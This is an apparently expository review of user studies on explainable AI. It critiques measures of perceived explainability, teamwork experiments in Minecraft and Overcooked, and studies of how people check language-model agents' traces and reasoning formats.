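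The researchers wrote a 30-item questionnaire to measure perceived explainability. They borrowed many statements from existing questionnaires and added others, including negative versions of the same ideas. People rated each statement from 1 to 7, and the researchers reversed the scores for the negative statements before adding up all 30, so totals could range from 30 to 210.

The statements cover usability (such as whether the explanations were useful), transparency (whether people understand why the agent used certain information) and simulatability (whether they could repeat its steps). People judge simulatability for themselves, and the statements don't test whether they can predict the agent. The agent also had no real reasoning process to predict, because the researchers had chosen its answers and written its reasons. Someone who strongly agrees that they could repeat the agent's steps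 is in effect saying that the explanation was easy to follow.

The group without explanations filled in the same questionnaire, including statements about how detailed and relevant the explanations were. Their average total was 158, or 5.3 per statement, well above the neutral point of 4. They had no explanations to rate, so they may have been rating the agent's suggestions or how obvious the answers seemed. The other groups' ratings probably reflect some of this too.

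### Ratings differed, but results did not

The table shows the average ratings. The last column shows agreement with a single statement presented after each puzzle, "I understand the reasoning behind the agent's suggestion". Negative numbers mean disagreement.

| Explanation | Explainability (30 to 210) | Trust (12 to 84) | Understood the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 | 51 |
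| Case-based | 172 | 66.2 | 57 |
| Templated language | 170 | 63.5 | 52 |
| Feature importance | 167 | 61.8 | 54 |
| Crowd-sourced | 166 | 60.5 | 65 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 | 54 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 | 44 |
| Probability scores | 145 | 61.3 | 35 |

People rated counterfactuals highest for explainability, and counterfactuals were the only kind of explanation they rated significantly above no explanation. They rated probability scores significantly below every other kind of explanation. They also rated probability scores below no explanation, but that difference was not significant.

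However, the ranking depends on which statement people rated. On the single statement about reasoning, they rated crowd-sourced explanations highest, significantly above counterfactuals, which came sixth of eight. Silva and colleagues put these answers in an appendix and warn against drawing firm conclusions from single statements.

The researchers were surprised that crowd-sourced explanations did so much better than probability scores, because they consider the information in both identical. But the crowd-sourced sentence also says that experts considered the question, which is a reason to believe the answer. A table of probabilities shows only the agent's confidence.

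The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, completion time, trust or how often they accepted right or wrong advice. Haag's meta-analysis likewise found no significant difference in performance between types of explanation. The abstract highlights the benefits of counterfactuals and the shortcomings of confidence scores, but the evidence for both is people's opinions. A designer who removed confidence scores for this reason might remove something useful, because in the image-recognition study by Labarta and colleagues, people were best at judging the model's answers when they had those scores.

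### Why a correlation across people can mislead

Perceived explainability correlated with accuracy (0.15), even though none of the explanations made a significant difference. To see how this can happen, suppose each group contains equal numbers of careful and hasty readers.

| | Counterfactuals | Probability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Careful readers | Rating 187, 11 right | Rating 155, 11 right |
| Hasty readers | Rating 167, 9 right | Rating 135, 9 right |
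| Group average | Rating 177, 10 right | Rating 145, 10 right |

Ratings and accuracy correlate at about 0.5 across these people. But giving everyone counterfactuals instead of probability scores would raise the average rating by 32 points without increasing the number of puzzles they get right. The correlation comes from differences in how careful readers are, which the choice of explanation doesn't change.

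This could have happened in several ways in the real experiment. Careful people may solve more puzzles and also get more out of an explanation. People saw their score rise or fall before they filled in the questionnaire, so success may have put them in a generous mood. Some may also have clicked at random. With the negative statements reverse-scored, random answers average 4 per statement, or 120 in total, far below every group's average. Random clickers would also do badly on the puzzles, so even a few of them would produce a positive correlation.

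A habit of giving high marks would help explain the stronger correlation with trust (0.56). Ten of the 30 statements are negative, so the effect of agreeing with everything would partly cancel out, but the effect of a generally favourable impression of the agent would not. Silva and colleagues argue that the correlation can't come from overlap between the questionnaires, which share no questions, but a favourable impression could still raise both scores.

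The correlation with accuracy is also very small and accounts for about 2% of the variation in ranks. Its rough 95% confidence interval is 0.03 to 0.26, which corresponds to 0.1% to 7% of the variation.

Suppose the whole correlation were causal after all. Counterfactuals raised explainability ratings by 0.70 standard deviations compared with no explanation. If each standard deviation of rating added 0.15 standard deviations of accuracy, counterfactuals would improve accuracy by

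0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 0.1 standard deviations.

That would be a fifth of a puzzle if individual scores had a standard deviation of two puzzles. It is also close to Haag's average of 0.09 for adding explanations to advice. So even the most favourable reading of the correlation implies only a small benefit.

### Two claims that the results don't support

The claim that explainability improves performance relies on the correlation between explainability and accuracy. Silva and colleagues used random assignment to test directly whether explanations improve accuracy, and they found no significant difference.

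The researchers suggest that trust accounts for part of the correlation, because people who trusted an agent that was right on nine of the 14 puzzles should score above average. Accepting all of the agent's advice gives a score of exactly nine, so this explanation works only if the average score is below nine. It also requires that people who trusted the agent more accepted more of its advice, but the researchers conclude from their results that trust was unrelated to accepting advice. Elsewhere in the paper, they propose the opposite, that the link between trust and accuracy has nothing to do with how often the agent was right.

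The second claim is a warning that several kinds of explanation may make people rely more on an agent, even when it is wrong. In the experiment, neither the kind of explanation nor its perceived explainability had a significant effect on how often people accepted advice. The closest support for the warning is in the appendix. When the agent was wrong, people with decision trees said they agreed with it more (11 on average) than people with feature importance or templated language (both about −14). But this compares explanations with each other, not with having none. The test also treated about 1,400 answers as independent, although each person gave several of them. The warning may well be right, since explanations increased acceptance of wrong advice in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, but the experiment comparing seven kinds of explanation is not evidence for it.

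Silva and colleagues also infer that people may accept a suggestion they disagree with, because average agreement with wrong suggestions was negative in five groups while acceptance hardly differed between groups. Group averages can't show this; the researchers would need to count how often the same person disagreed with a suggestion and still chose it.

### Effects the experiment could have missed

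The lack of significant differences doesn't show that the explanations work equally well. The 286 people were split into eight groups of about 36. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, before any correction for making many comparisons. For a difference of 0.09, the chance is about 7%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. Combining all seven explanation groups would lower the difference detectable with 80% probability only to about 0.5, because the group without explanations would still have about 36 people.

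The effects on explainability ratings were large enough to detect in such small groups. For example, the gap between counterfactuals and probability scores was 0.92 standard deviations. An explanation can easily change how people rate it, so a sample big enough to compare ratings may be far too small to compare accuracy. This problem is common when researchers measure opinions and performance in one experiment.

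Explanations may have affected trust, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. The three kinds of explanation rated highest for explainability were also rated highest for trust. But the group with no explanation came fourth on trust, ahead of the other four kinds, and all eight average trust ratings were within six points of each other.

Silva and colleagues also conclude that explanations may add little time, because they found no difference in completion time. The same caution applies here, because people's working speeds vary so much that a modest delay would be hard to detect.

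### Everyday puzzles

The researchers acknowledge that their puzzles test common sense and require little prior knowledge, and that experts doing their own work might respond differently. An agent is most useful when it has information the person lacks, but most people learn nothing new from an explanation of why Carl might want tea.

Some of the right answers are also debatable. In one puzzle, George wants to tour the European capitals and is about to study in Lyon. Participants have to say whether he will visit Paris, Madrid, London or Berlin first. Paris is the nearest, but nothing in the puzzle rules out the others. In another, Taylor gets sticky dough on his hands and flour on his clothes, and the possible remedies include both gloves and an apron. An explanation can help with such puzzles by giving a clue to what the question writer had in mind, but people don't need to guess a question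 writer's intent when they check a diagnosis or a loan decision.

The order of the puzzles may also have affected the ratings. The agent was right on the first four and wrong on half of the remaining ten, so people filled in the trust questionnaire soon after seeing its mistakes. All groups had the same order, so this doesn't bias the comparison between them, but the ratings might have been different if the agent had made the same number of errors at the start.

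### A shorter questionnaire

Thirty statements are a lot to answer after every experiment, so Silva and colleagues also made a 14-statement version. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping statements that people tend to answer alike. They dropped statements that fitted no group well and kept three groups, which they interpret as transparency, usability and simulatability. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.81 and 0.83 for each group, so people answered the statements within a group consistently.

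The groups may not measure what their names suggest. All five statements in the transparency group are negative, such as "I had trouble using the explanations to answer the question", and all nine statements in the other two groups are positive. People often answer negative statements alike because of their wording, so the analysis may have separated negative from positive statements instead of transparency from usability. The name "transparency" doesn't fit the content either, since having trouble using an explanation is a matter of usability.

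The shorter version also gives weaker results. It ranks the eight groups in the same order, but the only significant difference the researchers report is between counterfactuals and probability scores. Counterfactuals no longer rank significantly higher than no explanation.

To check the short version, the researchers recalculated alpha on random thirds of their data and got similar values. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few people, but the check used the same answers they had used to choose the statements. They say the short version still needs validation in an independent study, which could test whether people who score high on simulatability can predict what an agent will do.

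### Later use of the questionnaire

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 100 articles, lists the experiment as an example of how researchers measure usability, transparency and simulatability, but this doesn't validate the questionnaire. The survey's sample statement for simulatability, "I believe that I could provide an explanation similar to the agent's explanation", again measures participants' opinions.

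Gombolay, who also worked on the puzzle experiment, used a different questionnaire in the driving study with four formats. Tambwekar and Gombolay adapted it from a survey about online services by replacing "e-service" with "explainable agent".

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) included an explainability questionnaire, apparently the one from the puzzle experiment. The main text reports no scores from it, so the study doesn't help validate the questionnaire. The study's results on preference and performance are more informative.

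Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an agent suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a feature-importance map or a decision tree. The agent suggested the opposite of the best direction about 30% of the time. Unlike in the puzzles, the explanation in these cases contained a sign of the error that participants had already learned to recognise, such as a mention of the weather.

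In the first of two experiments, 30 people used all three kinds of explanation. They preferred sentences, and accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with maps. They took longer to read decision trees, but were less likely to make several mistakes in a row when using them. People showed no sign of doing best with the kind they liked best, though 30 people are too few to rule it out.

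The kind of explanation may have mattered here because it affected how easily people noticed the sign of an error, which was a mention of the weather. The puzzles had no such sign. Real agents don't reliably give one when they are wrong, so the result shows that people can use a warning sign if an explanation contains one, but not how often real explanations do.

The second experiment had 60 participants and tested agents that chose the kind of explanation for each person. One agent considered only which kinds the person said they wanted to see again. Another balanced this against the person's mistakes, by choosing at random with probabilities

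d_B = λ·d_P + (1 − λ)·d_T,

where d_P favours the kinds the person likes and d_T favours the kinds with which they make fewer mistakes. A model of the person's past choices predicted which way they would turn. If it expected them to choose correctly, λ was high and the agent mostly followed their preferences. If it expected a mistake, λ was low and the agent mostly chose what had worked for them before.

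During the drives, people gave more positive feedback to the agent that considered only their preferences. But they also accepted more wrong advice from it and took longer routes than they did with the balanced agent.

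## Teamwork with agents that act over many steps

In the driving experiment, the agent suggested a direction and the participant made the turn. An agent teammate, by contrast, acts on its own while the person is also acting. The person has to keep track of what the agent is doing, anticipate what it will do next and do their own work. Reading an explanation takes time and attention away from these tasks, so an explanation that helps when the person has time to study it may slow them down when they are busy.

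### Situational awareness

Situational awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around them and what is about to happen. Researchers usually divide it into three levels. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) wrote questions for each level about an agent in the video game Minecraft (paraphrased here).

| Level | What the person knows | Example question |
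|---|---|---|
| Perception | The current state of things | How much wood is in the chest? |
| Comprehension | How the agent is making its decisions | Does the agent consider what you are doing? |
| Projection | What will happen next | What will the agent do after its current action? |

The third level resembles the tests in which people predict an agent's next action. To measure situational awareness, researchers typically pause a simulation, blank the screen so that people can't look up the answers, and ask factual questions. This method is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The interruptions can distract people and make them perform worse, so Paleja and colleagues measured awareness and teamwork in separate experiments.

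Someone who follows an agent closely can lose track of their surroundings. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) describes an experiment that measures participants' awareness of a robot separately from their awareness of the surroundings. The robot searches for places where someone needs help, and the participant walks between them and completes a small task at each. The experiment compares an augmented-reality display, which places information in the participant's view of the scene, with a mobile screen that shows the same information.

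### Score, conflict and time

Gyevnar and Towers propose three objective measures of teamwork. Each can give a good result for a team that works together badly.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | How much work the team completes, or how well | Whether the explanation helped, and who did the work |
| Conflict | How often teammates block each other, duplicate work or miscommunicate | Teammates who keep out of each other's way but get little done |
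| Time | How long the team takes to finish | The quality of the work, and whether the agent did most of it |

Conflict is also hard to measure, because researchers have to decide what counts as a conflict in each task. Times are easy to record but vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

The main problem with the task score is that a team can do well without using the explanation, and a capable agent may not even need the person. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a study with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by preparing and serving dishes. The agent could do most of the work alone, so the team's score stayed about the same from round to round. But people delivered a growing share of the dishes, so they were learning something that the score didn't reflect. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via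 Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) found the same weakness in earlier research, where high scores typically came from the machine's independent actions rather than from collaboration. Researchers can check for this by counting each teammate's contributions or by recording how well the agent does with an idle partner.

### Building a house together

In both experiments by Paleja and colleagues, the task was to build a house from 89 pieces in Minecraft. The agent could gather materials and make tools, but only the person could place the pieces. The person always had a view of the agent's screen. There were three conditions:

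- no explanation
- a status message, which was a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood"
- a decision tree that showed the agent's current rule for choosing actions, with the active branch highlighted

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each condition and answered questions every two minutes. Explanations did not significantly change perception, probably because people could already see the agent's screen. Both kinds of explanation improved comprehension, and the decision tree improved it more. Only the tree significantly improved projection, and the effect was modest, with the three conditions accounting for about 8% of the variation within each person's scores.

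The gain in comprehension is less impressive than it sounds. Participants had nothing to do but watch, and some questions were about which facts the agent considered. The decision tree listed those facts, so people could answer these questions from memory.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the agent once in each condition, in random order. The researchers told them they were playing with three different agents, although all three had the same program. Half of the participants also saw the agent's guess about what they were doing. All 30 had at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft and had already built the house once on their own. The researchers used the times from these solo builds to divide them into 17 experts and 13 novices.

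| Compared with no explanation | Status message | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (48 people watching) | Better | Better |
| Projection (48 people watching) | No significant difference | Better |
| Novices' building time (13 people) | Faster | No significant difference |
| Experts' building time (17 people) | Slower (both explanations combined) | Slower (both explanations combined) |
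| Ratings of the agent (all 30 builders) | Closer to the person | Closer, more intelligent, a better teammate |

Novices finished significantly sooner with status messages than with the decision tree or no explanation. The condition accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in building time between the houses each novice built, though estimates from 13 people are very imprecise. The tree gave people the best understanding of the agent in the first experiment, but it didn't help novices build faster. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and also slower when they saw the agent's guess about their own actions as well as its rule.

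Unlike performance, ratings were similar for experts and novices, so the researchers combined them. People rated the agent with a decision tree as more intelligent and closer to them than the agent without an explanation. They also rated its qualities as a teammate and their working relationship with it more highly. A designer who relied on these ratings would choose the decision tree for everyone, even though novices performed better with status messages and experts performed better with no explanation.

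Paleja and colleagues also write that all users found the agent with a decision tree more trustworthy, but their results support this only for the 15 people who didn't see the agent's guess about their actions. The conditions didn't differ significantly in ratings of how smoothly the team worked together or how likeable the agent was.

The researchers think the explanations distracted experts more than they helped. This is plausible, since experts probably knew what a helpful partner would do next. But the researchers inferred this from building times, and participants' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers also split participants into experts and novices based on a pattern they found in the data, and the result for experts was only just significant (p ≈ 0.04). Testing whether explanations help novices and hinder experts therefore requires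 a larger experiment that defines the two groups in advance.

### Showing what the agent intends to do

An agent can show what it is about to do instead of explaining how it makes decisions. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) tested this in *Trusting Artificial Agents* with 60 people who played the cooking game Overcooked with an agent. Half of them saw the agent's intentions at three levels: its overall goal (such as making a soup), its next step (for example, fetching an onion) and its immediate movement (such as a step to the left). Everyone played 50 short games and then filled in a questionnaire.

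People who saw the intentions trusted the agent significantly more. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the intentions would report more trust about 64% of the time. Those who saw the intentions also thought the agent contributed more to the team. Ratings of the working relationship did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers had also expected higher scores, but the group that saw the intentions scored slightly lower. The difference was not significant (p = 0.37). By a rough calculation, it was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 lower to 0.27 higher, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

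The explanations did seem to change how people acted. Those who saw the agent's intentions pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up an ingredient or serving a dish. Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that these participants moved more efficiently because they adapted to the agent's plans. The result comes from an exploratory analysis and is only just significant (p = 0.046).

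The agent's basic planning algorithm may be one reason for the disappointing scores. Teams scored higher when the person did more, and lower when the person thought the agent contributed a lot. The researchers suggest that acting alone was more effective than trying to coordinate with this agent. If so, trusting it more had no practical benefit.

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) describes a similar result from a study by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues. Experienced operators of a remote-controlled robot trusted it more and felt that they collaborated better when it shared its intentions, but their performance did not improve significantly.

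### Showing what the agent believes about the person

Amitai and colleagues ran a larger experiment of their own, with 279 people in the analysis. Each participant moved a character towards one of four stations. The agent had to work out the station from the character's movements, then fetch the right tool and bring it there. One group could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, another could see this by pressing a button, and a third never saw it.

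The groups hardly differed in the number of steps teams needed (p = 0.97) or the time they took (p = 0.93). Displaying the agent's beliefs may add little when the agent's movements already reveal them. About 65% of participants noted that the agent responded to the direction they moved in.

The paper's subtitle claims that sharing these beliefs "Boosts Collaboration Perception, Not Performance", but the evidence for the boost is weak. Satisfaction and workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. The claim is based on people's written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes, and one of the researchers checked the sorting. For example, 49% of those who always saw the agent's beliefs described deliberately trying to influence it. These comments suggest that some people used the information to plan their moves, but not that they thought better of the collaboration.

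### When a teammate changes its mind

Explanations can also lower people's opinion of an agent. Fernandes and Sardinha had 38 people play four rounds of Overcooked with an agent that had learned its policy by trial and error. The policy's upper level picked a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and its lower level carried it out. The explanations stated the chosen subtask, for example in a sentence starting with "Now I'll". People in a pilot study couldn't keep up with constant messages, so the researchers showed messages only at moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and at least six seconds apart.

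| | No explanation | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Points gained per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

None of the differences in score or improvement was significant. The researchers suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent faster, but the group with explanations may have gained more points only because it started further behind. If scores rose in a straight line, that group's average went from about 100 to 128, while the average for people without explanations went from about 118 to 132. The explanations may have distracted people at first, or the groups may have differed by chance.

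The clearest result was that people who heard the explanations felt a weaker bond with the agent than people in either of the other groups. The difference remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 13 ratings. Fernandes and Sardinha think a speaking agent seems to make commitments, and this one couldn't keep them because it chose its subtask again at every time step. One participant complained that it would say it was "going to do A and then did B or C".

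The messages faithfully reported the agent's choice at that moment, but they were poor guides to what it would do next. The Minecraft agent, by contrast, finished each action before choosing another, which may be one reason its explanations improved people's ratings.

People who saw the messages as text did not feel a significantly weaker bond with the agent, perhaps because text is easy to miss in a fast game. One of them only noticed the messages in the last round. Another possible reason for the speech group's low ratings is that some people may have disliked the voice, which came from each participant's web browser. An experiment could tell these possible reasons apart by giving the same voice to an agent that sticks to its plans.

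Several participants also wanted more than reports of the agent's current subtask. One who heard the spoken messages said that real coordination was impossible because they couldn't tell the agent to act differently. Others wanted to know what it would do next. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) tested a display closer to the second request. A separate model learns to predict the agent's next several actions, and people see this forecast as they play Overcooked. The paper reports that the forecasts improved coordination with two kinds of learned agents. People can plan around a forecast, but it can mislead them if the agent does something else.

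## Checking the work of language-model agents

In Overcooked, the person watches the agent's every move, but people who give a task to a language-model agent often do something else until it finishes. An agent might search several museum websites and report a ticket price, and the person must decide whether the price is right without having watched the search. The main help they get is a trace of the agent's plan, reasoning and actions.

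### What a trace contains

The examples below are invented. They come from a search for the cheapest way to take a family to an aquarium.

| Part | Example | What a person can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find day prices, find annual pass prices, compare them | The original request |
| Reasoning | "The official site is slow, so I'll use a travel site" | Their own sense of what is reasonable |
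| Actions | Opened a page, clicked "Tickets" | The screenshots |
| Screenshots | The price page as the agent saw it | The live website |
| Summary | "Annual passes save $150" | All of the above |

Traces have become the usual explanation for such agents partly because they already exist. Developers originally had language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because this improved the answers. A trace also suits long tasks better than older kinds of explanation. Feature importance can show which words in a request mattered most, but it doesn't show that the agent opened the wrong page at step 12.

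Reasoning traces that help train a model aren't necessarily easy for people to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained small language models on four types of trace. Raw traces from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length, gave the best results in three of the four models. But in ratings from 100 people, who each rated one type, the R1 traces were the hardest to follow and the most tiring, while summaries of the same traces did much better. Some developers now show users only a summary, which is easier to read but may leave out the step where something went wrong. The study collected only ratings from people, so it can't show which type helps them find errors.

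A trace may also not reflect how the model produced its answer. *Formal Reasoning for Intelligent QA Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model's answers mostly stayed the same after researchers removed key steps from its reasoning or added noise to it. If the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, checking them doesn't show how the model reached it. The steps can still contain useful information, since reasoning traces helped other models predict a language model's behaviour in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

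People can check some of an agent's trace against what actually happened. They can see from a screenshot which travel site the agent used, although they can't check why it preferred that site. They have to look at the screen to catch errors this way. In one study of a browser agent, a participant believed that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, according to the text log, but the cart in the browser contained two.

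### Three small studies of a browser agent

The shopping cart comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with twelve people each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace lists every action, with summaries in between and screenshots alongside.

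In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together made errors in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but all three still got the wrong answer.

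Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps
- a text that justified the answer, with links from its phrases to screenshots (the citation design)
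- a checklist of what the task required, together with the assumptions the agent had made (the specification design)

Participants judged whether finished results were right and could always open the full trace. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

| Design | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
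| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

When the result was wrong, people did worst with the flowchart and best with the specification. They also liked the flowchart least and the specification most, though only slightly more than the citation design. The three designs therefore came in the same order for performance and preference. But when eight of the participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, they put the full trace first, although it came last for general preference.

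The comparison between designs is weak because each was tested on a different set of three tasks, two with wrong results and one with a right result. If the flowchart got the two hardest errors, it would come last however good it was. The percentages for wrong results also represent only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. The participants' reasons are more informative. Several who missed an error wrote that the agent's steps seemed reasonable or logical, and the flowchart shows little except the steps.

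### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The researchers built their final interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant part of the trace. They again wrote these by hand, following the agent's record, so if the trace wrongly reported that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick.

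Twelve new participants each judged eight results from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the results were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
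| Confidence, all judgements (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The confidence question asked people how sure they were of their own judgement. People who missed an error had judged the agent's result to be right, so high confidence in the last row also means high confidence in the agent.

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct results, not from finding more errors. The reported averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 errors with each interface, and that they rejected two correct results with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. People found errors about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but felt more confident about the ones they missed.

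Twelve people are too few to settle any of this. A study in which twelve people try both versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. The interval for accuracy includes both a large benefit and a moderate harm, so "no meaningful effect" here means that the result is inconclusive. The interval for time includes zero. The interval for confidence after a missed error only just excludes zero, and it is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. Its calculation also treats the confidence judgements as independent, although some must have come from the same people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and report effect sizes and intervals instead of significance tests.

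Small studies are better at revealing that a problem exists than at measuring how common it is. If a quarter of users tend to make a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of twelve participants makes it is 1 − 0.75¹², or about 97%. The studies are therefore good evidence that some experienced users accept a wrong result because the steps look sensible, but they are too small to estimate reliably how many do, or how much a better display would help.

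Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, so the interface might matter more there.

### Six layouts for a model's reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested more people on shorter tasks. They had GPT-5 solve 140 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering in six formats, and kept the 27 that it got right in every format. They then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces.

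The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, each judged one problem in all six formats. Some traces were correct and others contained a planted error. Participants said which step was wrong, if any. They also rated traces for another problem, then chose the format they preferred overall.

| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
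|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Slightly more people preferred a plan than preferred plain reasoning, and the other 10% saw no difference between the formats. However, people found far more errors with plain reasoning. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed formats but check the work better with plain ones.

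The results partly support this. People located errors 95.5% of the time with plain reasoning and 57.1% with the plan, a gap large enough to take seriously even with so few judgements. But 13 people preferred the plan and 11 preferred plain reasoning, while the series of smaller problems tied with plain reasoning. People also located errors almost as well with the smaller problems as with plain reasoning, so breaking a problem up didn't hide errors as the plan seems to have done.

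False alarms were most common with the smaller problems, at nearly three times the rate for plain reasoning. But each person judged each format only once, and some of those traces contained errors, so the rates probably come from about five false alarms for the smaller problems and two for plain reasoning. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Some of the ratings matched performance. People checked best with plain reasoning, and they also found it the easiest to understand and said they would rely on it most. More people chose it than any other format as the one that made errors easiest to detect. Performance differed mainly from overall preference, which may depend on things other than checking, such as how tidy a page looks.

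The planted errors also limit the comparison. For the factual questions, the researchers could plant errors cleanly only in the smaller-problems and template formats, so the other formats had errors only in arithmetic and logic, which may be easier to spot. The errors were planted in solutions to problems that GPT-5 solves in six different ways, and they may look quite different from the mistakes it makes when a problem is too hard for it.

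### Steps that people can check one at a time

People checking a long trace have to remember earlier steps as they check later ones. To avoid this, Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed a format in which each step includes its goal, premises and result, so that a person can check it without rereading the rest. Clicking on a step highlights the ones it depends on. If a person corrects a step, the model keeps the earlier steps and redoes the later ones.

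In an online experiment, 37 people used this format and 43 used ordinary reasoning to check a language model's solutions to four math word problems. Two of the solutions were wrong.

| Measure | Structured steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |

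People rated the structured steps as significantly more useful and easier to use, but they didn't judge the solutions more accurately. The evidence on ratings is a little weaker than it looks, because Schröppel tested only whether the structured steps scored higher. By a rough calculation, the gain in ease of use would still be significant in a test that allowed for a difference in either direction, but the gain in usefulness probably wouldn't.

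The six-point difference in accuracy wasn't significant either. By a similar calculation, its 95% interval runs from about 17 points worse to 5 points better with structured steps, so a large benefit is unlikely. The structured steps may also have made errors harder to spot, since only 13 of the 37 people who saw them correctly recognised at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary reasoning. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of structure, because making every step self-contained tripled the length of the model's output (including the formatting code).

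A better display can improve people's checking as well as their opinions. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports a controlled user study of three interactive formats, which present the model's reasoning as a chain of thought, a program or a graph. People checked the reasoning more accurately and faster with these formats than with an ordinary chain of thought. Schröppel had hoped for such a result on objective measures. The two experiments used different displays, so they don't contradict each other. But interaction alone can't explain why their results differ, because Schröppel's format was also interactive.

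Almost all of these experiments compare one trace with another and have no AI-only condition, so they can't show whether a trace helps at all. The direct answers in the experiment by Lim and colleagues come closest to such a condition, but the experiment asked people which step was wrong, which makes little sense for a format meant to have no steps.

### Editing plans and supervising actions

People can also step in before the agent has finished. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant that first wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, supervise its execution by approving, correcting or replacing each action, do both, or do neither. The six tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or setting an alarm, were simulated. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker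 than the GPT-5 in the later browser study, so we can infer little about current agents from its success rates.

| Tasks completed correctly | Assistant acts alone | Person supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's own plan | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

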